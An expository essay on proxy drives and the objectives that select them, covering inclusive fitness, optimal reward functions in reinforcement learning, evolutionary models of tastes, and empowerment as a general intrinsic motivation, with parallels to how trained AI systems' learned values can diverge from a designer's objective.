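# Proxy drives and the objective behind them: what the gap between empowerment and fitness implies for designing agents

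## Proxy drives, fitness, and evolution as a designer

A proxy drive leads a learner, whether animal or machine, to pursue something for its own sake because pursuing it used to promote a further objective. In animals, the drives include hunger, ambition and curiosity, and the objective is reproduction. The usual evolutionary explanation of why people like wealth and rank is that ancestors who sought them left more descendants than those who did not. The drives can persist without serving that objective, as in a woman who runs a regional bank, enjoys her wealth and rank, and has decided not to have children.

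A drive is *tied* to its objective when acting on the drive still promotes the objective in the learner's current circumstances. A *mismatch* is a situation in which the drive and the objective favor different actions. The banker's life appears to contain a mismatch, and a precise definition of the objective will help identify it.

### Fitness and inclusive fitness

Natural selection happens when organisms differ in inherited ways that affect how much they reproduce. Variants that lead to more copies of themselves become common. Biologists use the word *fitness* for expected reproductive success, compared with that of rivals in the same population. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, an early paper in evolutionary psychology, hold that fitness belongs to an inherited design and not to one individual's tally of offspring. If lightning kills a healthy animal before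 it breeds, that doesn't make its design less fit. So the banker's childlessness is, on its own, weak evidence about the fitness of her drives. Better evidence would be how people with similar drives fare on average.

Besides spreading through its bearer's own children, a gene can spread by making her help relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. Worker bees, the standard example, have no offspring and feed their mother's larvae. The biologist Bill Hamilton worked out how to count both routes in 1964 and called the result *inclusive fitness*. *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin, 2024) explains his calculation. It starts with the offspring an individual raises, subtracts those due to help from others, and adds back those lost to harm from others. It then adds the offspring that the individual causes others to have, weighted by relatedness, which is one half for a full sibling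 and one eighth for a cousin.

Suppose a woman raises three children, one of whom she could not have raised without her brother, and her help lets her sister raise two extra children. Her inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 + (½ × 2) = 3. If the banker's money lets a sister raise two extra children, the banker's inclusive fitness is 1, the same as if she had raised one child unaided. Under Hamilton's rule, a helping trait spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring.

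### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists can explain an animal's behaviour by its proximate cause, which is the mechanism at work in the animal, or by its ultimate cause, which is the history of selection that put the mechanism there. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made this distinction in 1961, using the example of a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch one night in late August and flew south. As *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* retells the example, the bird migrates because of an inherited programme, and it has the programme because ancestors that behaved in the same way reproduced successfully. This explanation doesn't require the warbler to have a goal of reproducing.

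In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided proximate and evolutionary explanations into two parts each. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, uses fever to illustrate. A full proximate account covers how the body detects infection and raises its temperature, and how that machinery develops in an individual. A full evolutionary account covers the machinery's history in the lineage and the advantage it gave. Mayr originally used the word "ultimate" but later preferred "evolutionary". Laland and colleagues, in *More on how and why*, want to keep the distinction but drop "ultimate", partly because the word lumps a trait's function together with its history.

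Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, apply the distinction to curiosity. Curiosity makes an animal explore, and animals have it because, on average, it raised the inclusive fitness of the populations that had it. A drive that is beneficial on average can still reliably cause harm in some unusual circumstance, or can become harmful if circumstances change after it evolves. Evolution explains the resulting behaviour whether or not it is harmful, so knowing that a drive evolved doesn't show whether it is still tied to fitness.

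### Four layers

Arguments about what someone "really" wants need a finer distinction than a two-way split. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) provides one using the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. A fitness function *F* scores an agent's whole lifetime, while a reward function *r* gives the agent a number for each state it finds itself in. The agent uses these numbers to learn values, which are estimates of how much reward each situation will lead to, and its behaviour follows from those values. An optimal reward function, which need not resemble *F*, is the *r* that maximises the expected value of *F*(*h*), where *h* is the history of an agent that learns from *r* in an environment drawn from some range of environments.

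In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one lifetime to the next. Each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and judged them by fitness alone. Every reward function that beat the best one based purely on fitness included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Performance peaked at 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1, and some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough. The best agents had a built-in dislike of thirst, learned where the water was in each lifetime, and walked back and forth between water and food.

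Singh and colleagues searched the reward functions exhaustively, which nature cannot do. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) is closer to biology because it lets reward functions evolve in a simulated population. Too generous a food supply stopped rewards from evolving, and the rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. A plausible reading is that selection shapes a reward only to the extent that it affects who survives and breeds.

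Curiosity is probably part of the reward function. Singh and colleagues cite psychological evidence that animals explore and play without first learning to associate these activities with food or some other bodily need. Their second experiment shows how selection could produce such a reward. The agent's world held two boxes, which were empty for the first 10,000 steps and held food afterwards. The best of some 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than other states for a hungry agent. Agents with that reward function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes with no immediate benefit, then ate as soon as food appeared. The set-up guarantees that early play is useful later, so the result shows only a possible origin for curiosity.

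Money is most likely a learned value. Coins and bank balances are too recent for selection to have built a specific reward for them, and a child has to learn what they bring. Status is harder to classify. Deference from other people may be pleasant from the start, but people have to learn to value the signs of it, such as a job title or a corner office. Even for a sweet taste, the line between a reward and a learned prediction of reward is blurred. Salge and colleagues suspect that the desires for money and leadership both come from a wish to control one's surroundings, which *empowerment*, a formal measure of an agent's control over its future, is meant to capture.

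An AI system trained by reinforcement learning has four layers as well, at least on paper.

| Layer | The banker | The grid agent | An AI system trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective that selects | Inclusive fitness | Steps without hunger | The result by which developers keep or discard versions |
| Reward function | Built-in pleasure in food, novelty and perhaps deference | Reward for eating, penalty for thirst | A scoring rule, such as a test that a program passes or fails |
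| Learned values | The worth she attaches to money and titles | The worth of squares near food and water | Learned estimates of what leads to a high score |
| Behaviour | A career and no children | Walking between food and water | The system's answers and actions |

People dispute whether the banker's column matches the last one, partly because engineers write or train the reward function deliberately. The layers are useful even to someone who rejects the comparison, because "the banker's goals differ from evolution's" might mean that her rewards no longer promote fitness or that she has learned to value things her rewards never favoured. These claims call for different remedies.

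### Evolution has no plan

The first row of the table contains a figure of speech. A *designer's objective* here is the quantity by which a selecting or training process keeps some learners and discards others. Developers can intend theirs, but nobody intends fitness, and selection cannot anticipate future conditions. Tooby and Cosmides argue that conception fixes an organism's genes, and the process that assembled them could not have anticipated the life that follows, so present conditions cannot explain an animal's present design. When behaviour promotes fitness today, it does so because today resembles the past in the respects that matter to the mechanism behind it. In their words, "the organism blindly executes the programs it inherits". This view is commonly summarised as organisms being adaptation-executers and not fitness-maximisers.

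Their best example comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy and later showed little sexual interest in one another. Humans seem to have a mechanism that dampens desire between people who spent a long time close together in early childhood. Such closeness was a reliable sign of kinship among foragers, but not among children raised in a communal nursery, so the mechanism steered them away from suitable partners.

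Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against colleagues who sought to explain behaviour by its present benefit. They quote the primatologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested that the variety of social strategies in a species could express a single deep rule such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". A researcher who took this view would look for a hidden benefit in avoiding one's nursery-mates, and in the banker's decision too. Tooby and Cosmides object that a sufficiently inventive researcher can always find such a benefit. They accept that treating animals as maximisers can be a helpful heuristic and that a close fit between behaviour and fitness is worth documenting, but the fit itself then needs to be explained. The kibbutz evidence seems to support them, because a general rule for maximising offspring would have distinguished nursery-mates from kin.

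### Do organisms maximise inclusive fitness?

A subtler claim survives this criticism: selection shapes animals to behave *as if* they were maximising fitness, even if no animal has fitness as a goal. Hamilton thought so, and many biologists learn it as a principle. Biologists disagree about whether it's true and whether inclusive fitness is the right quantity. The dispute has been most bitter since 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued for dropping inclusive fitness altogether. More than 130 scientists signed one of the replies.

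Part of the dispute over inclusive fitness is about how to count offspring. Hamilton's method assigns each offspring to whoever caused it, which works only if the effects of different individuals add up and the benefit of an act depends on the actor alone. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, agrees with the critics that real populations will rarely meet these conditions exactly. For instance, an animal that gives an alarm call reveals its position to the predator, so it may benefit less from its neighbour's call. The benefit then depends on the recipient as well as the caller.

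Birch avoids this problem by considering only very small changes. If mutants call with probability *q* + *δ* and other animals with probability *q*, the direct effects of the extra calling are proportional to *δ*, while the troublesome interaction is proportional to *δ*², which is negligible when *δ* is tiny. So if complex adaptations accumulate through small steps, as Hamilton believed, inclusive fitness is approximately well defined for those steps. It also has an advantage over a plain count of offspring. Selection might first improve how an animal feeds itself, then make it more generous to kin, then reduce the reproductive loss from that generosity. The second stage lowers the animal's own reproduction, but all three raise its inclusive fitness. Birch therefore treats inclusive fitness as a criterion of improvement, but denies that it guarantees an optimum. Drift, an unstable environment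 or awkward genetics can stall the improvement or prevent it from starting.

Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, defend the stronger claim that organisms tend towards maximising, but they change the quantity being maximised. They leave out Hamilton's subtraction and count all of an individual's own offspring, so the woman with three children and a helpful brother scores 4 instead of 3. The standard objection is that this counts the brother's help twice, once for him and once for her. They answer that the error disappears if her total is compared with what it would have been had she alone behaved differently. They expect organisms to maximise something because most genes in a body benefit when it works well. A gene that gets itself into more than half of the offspring at the others' expense can spread for a while, but selection then favours genes elsewhere in the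 genome that suppress it.

Rubin doubts a popular argument for giving inclusive fitness this role, which is that an organism controls the help it gives but not the help it receives. She points out that relatedness is a statistic of the population, and an organism doesn't control that either. If it did, it would also control how much help it received, and an ordinary count of its offspring would fill the role just as well.

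None of these positions implies that the banker secretly wants descendants. Even Fromhage and Jennions compare only the phenotypes available in a given environment, and they don't claim that fitness increases over evolutionary time. Birch's more cautious reading is enough for studying proxy drives. On his reading, inclusive fitness is the standard by which selection kept some small changes and eliminated others, in environments that may no longer exist.

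Her case raises three questions. When do drives stop serving the objective that produced them? What keeps this rare, given that selection has no foresight? And what can the designer of an artificial agent, who can at least try to look ahead, learn from the answers?

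## Why selection builds drives for intermediate goals

No known animal wants only fitness and works out everything else from that goal. Animals have separate desires for things like food, sex, rank and novelty, even though these desires can lead a person to overeat until ill or put a promotion ahead of a family. Much of the reason is that an animal that wanted only fitness would have to learn which of its actions lead to descendants, and a single life provides very little evidence about that.

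### Too few births to learn from

Suppose a forager can live on either of two patches. Her chance of giving birth in any year is 21% on patch A and 20% on patch B. She would have 5% more children on average on patch A, which is a large advantage for natural selection. To discover this herself, she would have to try both patches and count births.

A standard formula shows how long this would take. Say she accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Those two choices set a multiplier of (1.96 + 0.842)², or about 7.85. The number of breeding years she needs on each patch is

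7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.79) ÷ (0.21 − 0.20)² ≈ 25,600.

The sum in the middle measures how much births vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference she is looking for. With twenty breeding years in a lifetime, she would need about 1,280 lifetimes on each patch. Even if patch A doubled her yearly chance of a birth to 40%, the test would take 79 years on each patch.

Now let her compare meals instead. Meals on patch A have 10% more calories on average, and single meals vary around the average with a standard deviation of 30%. She needs

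7.85 × 2 × 0.30² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 141

meals on each patch, which is about seven weeks' eating at three meals a day.

Foragers don't run significance tests, and she could instead choose whichever patch has done better so far. That lowers the numbers, but the contrast remains. She would choose correctly about 52% of the time after ten years on each patch, barely better than chance, and about 77% of the time after ten meals on each.

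*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) summarises an argument of this kind that the economist Arthur Robson made in 2001. Robson's agents have to learn from experience which foods are most useful in their environment. If they care only about descendants, their samples are too small to learn from. Caring about intermediate goals, such as getting certain nutrients, eases the problem.

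Calories are a useful guide only if they are linked to births, and the forager can't check that link. Selection can act on it because selection operates across whole populations, and 25,600 females live through 25,600 breeding years in a single year. If daughters inherited their mothers' tastes, a taste that raised reproduction by 5% would grow from 1% to 99% of a large population in about 190 generations.

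### Tangled causes and costly plans

Births also come long after most of the behaviour that made them possible, with many other events in between. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. The odds vary with the partner's health, age and other visible features, so an animal that learned only from births would have to work out the effect of each from a handful of births.

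Computer programs have the same difficulty when rewards are rare. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player moves between rooms and collects objects such as keys. The program gets a reward only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room. A program that explores by making occasional random moves almost never completes the sequence that earns a first reward, and without that reward it can't start learning.

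An animal that knew all the relevant probabilities would still have to plan. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten moves and about a trillion of twenty. Good planning methods avoid listing them all, but they need an accurate model of how one situation leads to another, and such a model is hard to inherit. Selection can easily adjust how much an animal likes carrots, because animals with the more useful taste leave more offspring, however complicated the reason it is useful. Building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health would be much harder. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a summary of current knowledge of nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would probably still be a worse guide than our tastes. More brainpower would help, but human brains already use a lot of energy, and the large heads of human babies make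 childbirth dangerous.

### The optimal reward problem

These difficulties suggest that a learner might achieve more of an objective by pursuing something else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general problem, of which the thirsty grid agent was one case. In symbols, the best reward function is

*r*⋆ = the *r* in *R* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)], where *h* ∼ ⟨*A*(*r*), *e*⟩ and *e* ∼ *P*.

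Here *A* is the learner, *R* is the set of reward functions it could use, *P* gives the probability of each environment *e*, and ∼ means "is drawn from". As before, *F* scores the history *h* of a whole lifetime. The designer estimates the average score by running the learner with each candidate *r* in many sampled environments.

The set *R* has to include a reward function that rewards fitness directly, such as by giving one point for each child. The best reward function in *R* therefore does at least as well as this one, and whenever it does better, selection favours animals that want something other than fitness.

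Singh and colleagues' foraging experiment shows how large the difference can be. A simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps on a small grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at its end. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and each worm it ate added one point of fitness.

The bird built a model of its world from experience and planned thoroughly with that model. But it assumed that its current observation contained everything relevant, so it ignored which corridors it had just checked. Its model predicted food wherever it had found food before. The researchers tested three reward functions in 200 sampled environments each.

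| What the bird found rewarding | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.09 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a bonus for actions it had not taken recently | 408.7 |

The bonus was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earned nothing, and repeating it after 100 steps earned 0.99. In the best reward function, this bonus had a weight of 0.989 and eating had 0.147. The bird rewarded for novelty was just as wrong about where to find worms as the bird rewarded only for eating, but its reward made it leave places where it falsely expected food and search the corridors systematically.

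The gap between 1.09 and 408.7 reflects how poorly this bird's memory suited its world. A bird that remembered which corridors it had visited might not have needed a bonus. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness-based reward would lead to the fittest behaviour given a suitable learning method, a stable world and enough time. They add that fitness depends on the animal's entire life, including the time it spends learning.

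Their two-box experiment illustrates the problem of limited time. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step, and only a closed box could supply food. Waiting for a box to close therefore took ten steps on average, longer than the average walk to the other box. Learners with the best fitness-based reward usually stayed beside one box anyway. Learners with the best reward function overall, which favoured opening boxes, ran back and forth between the two. In a version where food was available from the start, a hungry learner received 0.1 or 0.2 points for a half-open box, although opening it added nothing to fitness. With some reward functions, learners kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

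Engineers often speed up learning with temporary hints, called shaping rewards, that do not change which behaviour is best. These hints would not have been enough for the bird, because a drive has to last as long as the limitation it makes up for. The bird needed to keep exploring all its life, and the influence of shaping rewards fades as learning continues.

### Letting the evaluations evolve

Singh and colleagues wrote down a fitness function and searched for rewards that served it. Nearly two decades earlier, Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had asked whether creatures could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their simulated world contained plants to eat, trees for shelter, walls and carnivores. Nobody scored the creatures, which reproduced if they gathered enough energy and died if they starved or suffered too much damage.

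Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The action network turned what the creature saw into a movement. The evaluation network turned the same information into a single number for how good the situation looked. A movement became more likely in similar situations if the number rose after it, and less likely if the number fell. Learning changed the action network throughout the creature's life, while the evaluation network changed only between generations. Evolution therefore supplied both the creature's first behaviour and the standard it used to revise that behaviour.

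Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more successful than those with either alone. They published no statistical tests and left out many details needed to repeat the work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each type of population, stopping every trial after 2,000 steps. Populations with learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average, and those with learning alone lasted 1,015. Those with evolution alone lasted 837, fewer than the 864 for creatures that wandered at random.

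The remake supports the original ranking, but learning accounts for most of the benefit. That may be because 2,000 steps give evolution little time to work. Ackley and Littman followed one successful population into the millions of steps and made their most interesting observations in that run. One was the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that ancestors had to learn becomes inborn over generations. For example, creatures might first learn to approach plants, and their descendants might do so from birth.

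The other was an effect they called *shielding*, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation from selection. If creatures flee carnivores by instinct, a mutation that makes the evaluation network score carnivores as good will do little harm at first, because the instinct keeps the creatures away before learning can weaken it. The mutation can therefore spread by chance. If later creatures have a weaker instinct, or live long enough for learning to overcome it, their evaluations will train them to approach carnivores.

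The long-lived population eventually died out, which Ackley and Littman attributed partly to shielding. This is only one population in one simulated world, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave shielding to future work. The mechanism is still plausible, because selection can remove a bad evaluation only when it affects what animals do. If shielding does occur, sensible behaviour is weak evidence that the drives behind it are sound.

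### Selection as an employer

Economists reached similar conclusions from a different starting point. In a principal–agent problem, a principal wants a result but has to rely on an agent who knows things the principal doesn't, as when a shop owner sets a commission and leaves the salesman to judge each customer. Economists call whatever the agent tries to maximise *utility*. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012), a set of slides, treats natural selection as the principal and the individual as the agent. Selection sets the individual's utility function, and the individual chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Each has only partial information about the circumstances that determine which action is fittest. One conclusion is that an action's utility depends on more than its fitness value, which implies that people will give up offspring for other goods.

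Samuelson and Swinkels work out a model of this kind. An animal chooses once in its life whether to accept or reject an option such as food. It succeeds, which can mean surviving to reproduce, with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. The true benefit of accepting is Δ = *p* − *q*, which the animal estimates as δ from imperfect clues about *p* and *q*. Success gives it a utility of 1, and accepting itself adds a utility *y*, which may be negative, so the animal accepts when *y* + δ is greater than zero.

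If the animal interpreted its clues correctly, the best *y* would be zero. It would eat whenever eating helped and would have no need to enjoy food. In general, Samuelson and Swinkels prove, the best *y* satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0.

The animal is undecided when its estimate δ equals −*y*. Under the equation, accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average in those cases. A taste for the act itself is therefore useless only if the two options are equally good on average when the animal estimates that they are.

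In one of their examples, the animal knows its exact chance of success if it eats, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its clue about going without food is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but is worthless because the true chance is always ⅓. When the two options look equal to the animal, its chance from eating averages ½, so eating is better by an average of ½ − ⅓ = ⅙. More generally, when it estimates the benefit of eating as δ, the real benefit averages ⅙ + ½δ. This falls to zero when δ is −⅓, so the best taste for food is worth *y* = ⅓. The animal then eats unless eating looks worse by more than ⅓.

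If the real benefit averages *a* + *b*δ, with both numbers positive, the best *y* is *a*/*b*. A small *b* means the animal's estimates reveal little about the real benefit. If *b* were 1/60 in the example, *y* would be 10, and the animal would always eat, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking is like this. People can hold off for a few seconds, but they so rarely have a good reason to hold off longer that the urge overrides their judgement.

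In this model, tastes correct errors, so their strength need not match the importance of the act. An animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate pleasure in courtship, however much its reproduction depends on courting. Only errors in close decisions matter, so an animal that overrates food on the whole may still benefit from a taste for it if it underrates food when the choice is close.

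The model also offers an explanation of temptation. A hunter probably has good recent evidence about the dangers of a hunting trip but poor evidence about the chance of a famine next year. Selection therefore favors letting his beliefs influence whether he hunts, but making him eat a steak that is already in front of him, even if he thinks food is plentiful. A strong liking for steak would send him on too many dangerous hunts. A moderate liking, combined with discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten, suits both situations. Someone who hides the cashews before dinner is managing this discomfort. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that such inner conflict could be useful in the environment where it evolved, so it need not be an error or a sign that the environment has changed.

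All of this depends on their assumption that the animal must use the same rule to interpret every clue, whatever its source. Without that restriction, selection could give the animal perfect reasoning and a desire for success alone. They concede that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that any brain must use rules that are coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. This seems right for animals in general, but it leaves open how large the remaining errors are, and hence how strong the tastes should be.

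In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (2011), Robson and Samuelson extend this kind of reasoning to choices over time. Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much satisfaction their choices will bring. The banker, for example, may expect more happiness from her next promotion than she will get. Robson and Samuelson argue that this gap between the utility that guides a choice and the utility experienced afterward may solve a design problem for evolution.

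### When a difference in content is a defect

In the foraging experiment and in Samuelson and Swinkels' model, the learner keeps some desire for the objective itself. The bird still finds eating rewarding, and the hunter still values success. Most real animals show no sign of wanting fitness. One likely reason is that the bird could detect each point of fitness as it ate, whereas no animal can detect its inclusive fitness. An animal would have to know which of its sister's young would have died without its help. A reward has to respond to something the animal can sense, such as sweetness, warmth or the presence of an infant. This explanation is less complete for people, who know where children come from and could in principle have evolved a stronger wish for them.

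Still, the banker's desire for rank can be for something other than fitness without being defective. It would be a defective means to fitness if selection could have produced a different set of drives that would leave more descendants in the conditions she lives in.

In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided for themselves when to mate and learned from a reward based on energy. As the agents learned, they lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. The researchers restored reproduction by adding a reward that agents received every time they mated. Both rewards were proxies, since neither was for having offspring, but only the second encouraged reproduction.

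## Empowerment as a general proxy for fitness

If an animal has separate drives for food, sex and rank, selection has to build each one, and a change of body or habitat may require a different set. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a single drive that might serve many of the same purposes. They start from the problem that populations are finite and often small, so deaths alone seem to provide too little feedback to shape behaviour for every situation. An animal might survive better with a standard that works for any kind of body and that it can apply immediately, without a long history or knowledge of the whole world.

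Klyubin and colleagues found their candidate for a general proxy by comparing things that different organisms seek. A bacterium that feeds on sugar lives longer where sugar is plentiful, so it has more chances to move to places where it can reproduce. A chimpanzee with high status has a wider choice of mates. A person with money has more opportunities. In each case the organism ends up able to do more. Players of the board game Othello similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to a player. A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), turns the idea into advice: "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

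For empowerment to be a general proxy for fitness, animals have to pursue it, and pursuing it has to leave them with more descendants. Most of the research is about whether they pursue it.

### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin and colleagues measure an agent's control by how much of what it does shows up in what it later observes. They calculate this using information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Simply counting the available actions would be a poor measure of control, because an agent might have a hundred actions that all lead to the same result.

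Suppose someone sends messages to the next room by switching a lamp on or off. If the lamp always responds correctly, each signal can answer one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information. If the lamp does the opposite 11% of the time, each signal conveys only about half a bit on average. If it does the opposite half the time, the signals convey nothing. The *channel capacity* is the highest average number of bits per signal that the sender could convey by choosing how often to use each one. With this lamp, the best choice is to use "on" and "off" equally often. A sender who always chose "on" would convey nothing, but the capacity would stay the same because it measures the most the sender could convey.

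Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later observations:

empowerment = the maximum over *p*(*a*) of *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*).

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each sequence, and *S* is what the agent observes after the last action. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about that observation, in bits, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty left once the actions are known. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the formula as combining variety and control. Static on a screen varies a lot, but it gives no empowerment to a viewer who can't affect the pattern.

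When each action has only one possible result, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can reach and tell apart. Suppose an agent on a five-by-five grid can sense its position and, at each step, move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. From the centre, the 25 possible two-step sequences lead to 13 different cells, so the agent's two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner, they lead to only 6 cells, or 2.58 bits. An agent that maximizes two-step empowerment will therefore walk to the centre and stay there.

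Empowerment depends as much on what an agent can perceive as on what it can do. On a grid without edges, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it stands. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. Near the box, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because it could arrive at the same cell with the box in different places. When they made the agent unable to see the box, its empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere, although it could still push the box.

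Measuring empowerment through an agent's perception also creates a loophole. Jacob Cannell, who makes some of the boldest claims for empowerment in his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, points out that an agent could score highly by standing in front of a mirror, where its every movement changes what it sees. Many later researchers avoid this by measuring an agent's influence on future states of the world instead of on its observations.

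### A nest on the grid

Suppose one corner of the five-by-five grid is now a nest. An agent that enters it produces two offspring but cannot move for the next two steps. All its actions leave it in the same cell, so its two-step empowerment there is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An agent that only maximises empowerment prefers every other cell, so it never breeds.

Planning further ahead doesn't solve the problem. Over twenty steps, an agent that senses only its position can reach all 25 cells from any cell, including the nest. Its empowerment is therefore 4.64 bits everywhere, which gives it no reason to prefer one cell to another, so it would breed only by accident.

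Suppose the agent can also sense whether it has offspring, and that it can breed in the nest only once. Before breeding, it can end up with offspring in any of the 25 cells, or without offspring in any of the 24 cells outside the nest, for a total of 49 outcomes, or 5.61 bits. After breeding, only the 25 outcomes with offspring remain, or 4.64 bits. The option to breed therefore adds nearly one bit of empowerment, which the agent loses when it breeds.

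Real parents may get some control back, for example from children who work on the farm or look after them in old age. But the grid shows why we can't rely on a drive for options to produce descendants. *Empowerment*, a survey of research on the measure by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), similarly warns engineers that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out a goal if reaching it leaves the agent with little empowerment. For much the same reason, Griffioen and colleagues' simulated agents needed a separate reward for mating.

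### The behavioural empowerment hypothesis

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues use this example to suggest that people value being prepared, without working out how each possession affects their survival or reproduction. Their *behavioural empowerment hypothesis* holds that evolved organisms act as though they were maximising their empowerment, at least "in absence of specific goals".

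This is the weak form of the hypothesis, and any mixture of drives and habits with roughly the right effect would satisfy it. In the strong form, organisms actually compute their empowerment. Salge and colleagues don't propose the strong form for animals. The computation needed for an exact calculation grows quickly with the number of steps, since an agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten, although an animal might use a rough approximation.

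The words "in absence of specific goals" limit the hypothesis a good deal. An animal that is hungry or ready to mate has a specific goal, so the nest is a counterexample to the more ambitious idea that empowerment could replace the other drives, not to the hypothesis itself.

Much of the evidence comes from artificial agents that get no reward for any particular task. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that the cells with the most ten-step empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. A calculation that looks only a few steps ahead can therefore pick out places that are well connected overall, though Salge and colleagues caution that this fails if the world is very different beyond the agent's horizon. Empowerment also gives agents a reason to avoid death. Once a predator has eaten an agent, the agent's empowerment is zero because all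 its actions have the same effect.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) uses empowerment to balance a simulated pendulum upright. The controller gets no reward for balancing and, at each moment, chooses the action that leads to the most empowered state. The paper explains why this works by showing that, when an agent's actions are weak, its empowerment depends on how sensitive the system's later states are to small pushes. An upright pendulum is very sensitive because a slight push either way sends it into a quite different motion, while the same push barely moves a pendulum hanging at rest.

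Cannell lists other successes, including agents that use keys, escape predators, open doors, and learn to run and hop. These results show that empowerment can produce sensible behaviour without a specified task. They are less convincing as evidence about animals, because researchers chose the horizon and the sensors, and having options helps in most of the tasks. Salge and colleagues regard such demonstrations as a first step towards supporting the hypothesis. The demonstrations also do not establish whether the behaviour promotes fitness, because agents such as pendulum controllers do not reproduce.

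### A comparison with human play

People are a better test. Cannell says that empowerment and related measures explain human behaviour better than task reward does, even in games that keep score. He relies on *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, in which Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) studied three Atari games and the building game *Minecraft*. Their seven kinds of agent included some that learned to score points, some that learned to find new experiences, one that moved at random and one that did nothing. They collected more than two billion frames from 26 pairings of agent and game.

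The researchers reduced each frame to an 8×8-pixel image with four brightness levels. To measure how closely an agent resembled human players, they divided the number of distinct images that both had seen by the number that either had seen. They then checked which other measures of an agent's behaviour correlated with this one.

| Measure of the agent's behaviour | Correlation with similarity to human play |
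|---|---|
| Variety of images seen (input entropy) | 0.89 |
| Amount learned about the game (information gain) | 0.79 |
| Points scored (task reward) | 0.67 |
| Influence on the next image (empowerment) | 0.66 |

Cannell's statement is therefore right about the two measures related to curiosity but wrong about empowerment, which did no better than the game's own score. Matusch and colleagues make the same mistake in their closing discussion, where they say all three measures beat task reward. In *Breakout*, the agent that moved at random had the most empowerment. It was also the least human-like, apart from the agent that did nothing.

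This isn't strong evidence against the behavioural hypothesis either. Matusch and colleagues measured the influence that agents actually had over a single step, whereas the hypothesis is about the influence they could have, often over many steps. The correlations are also probably all too high, because four of the 26 pairings involve the agent that did nothing, which came last or joint last on every measure.

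### Status, fun and curiosity

Cannell argues that the human drives for power, knowledge, status, curiosity and fun all derive from empowerment. He estimates that reproduction comes about 10¹¹ cycles of neural activity after birth, which is too distant to plan for, and proposes empowerment as a nearer goal that helps with almost everything. His two exceptions are sexual attraction and the feelings that lead people to help family and allies.

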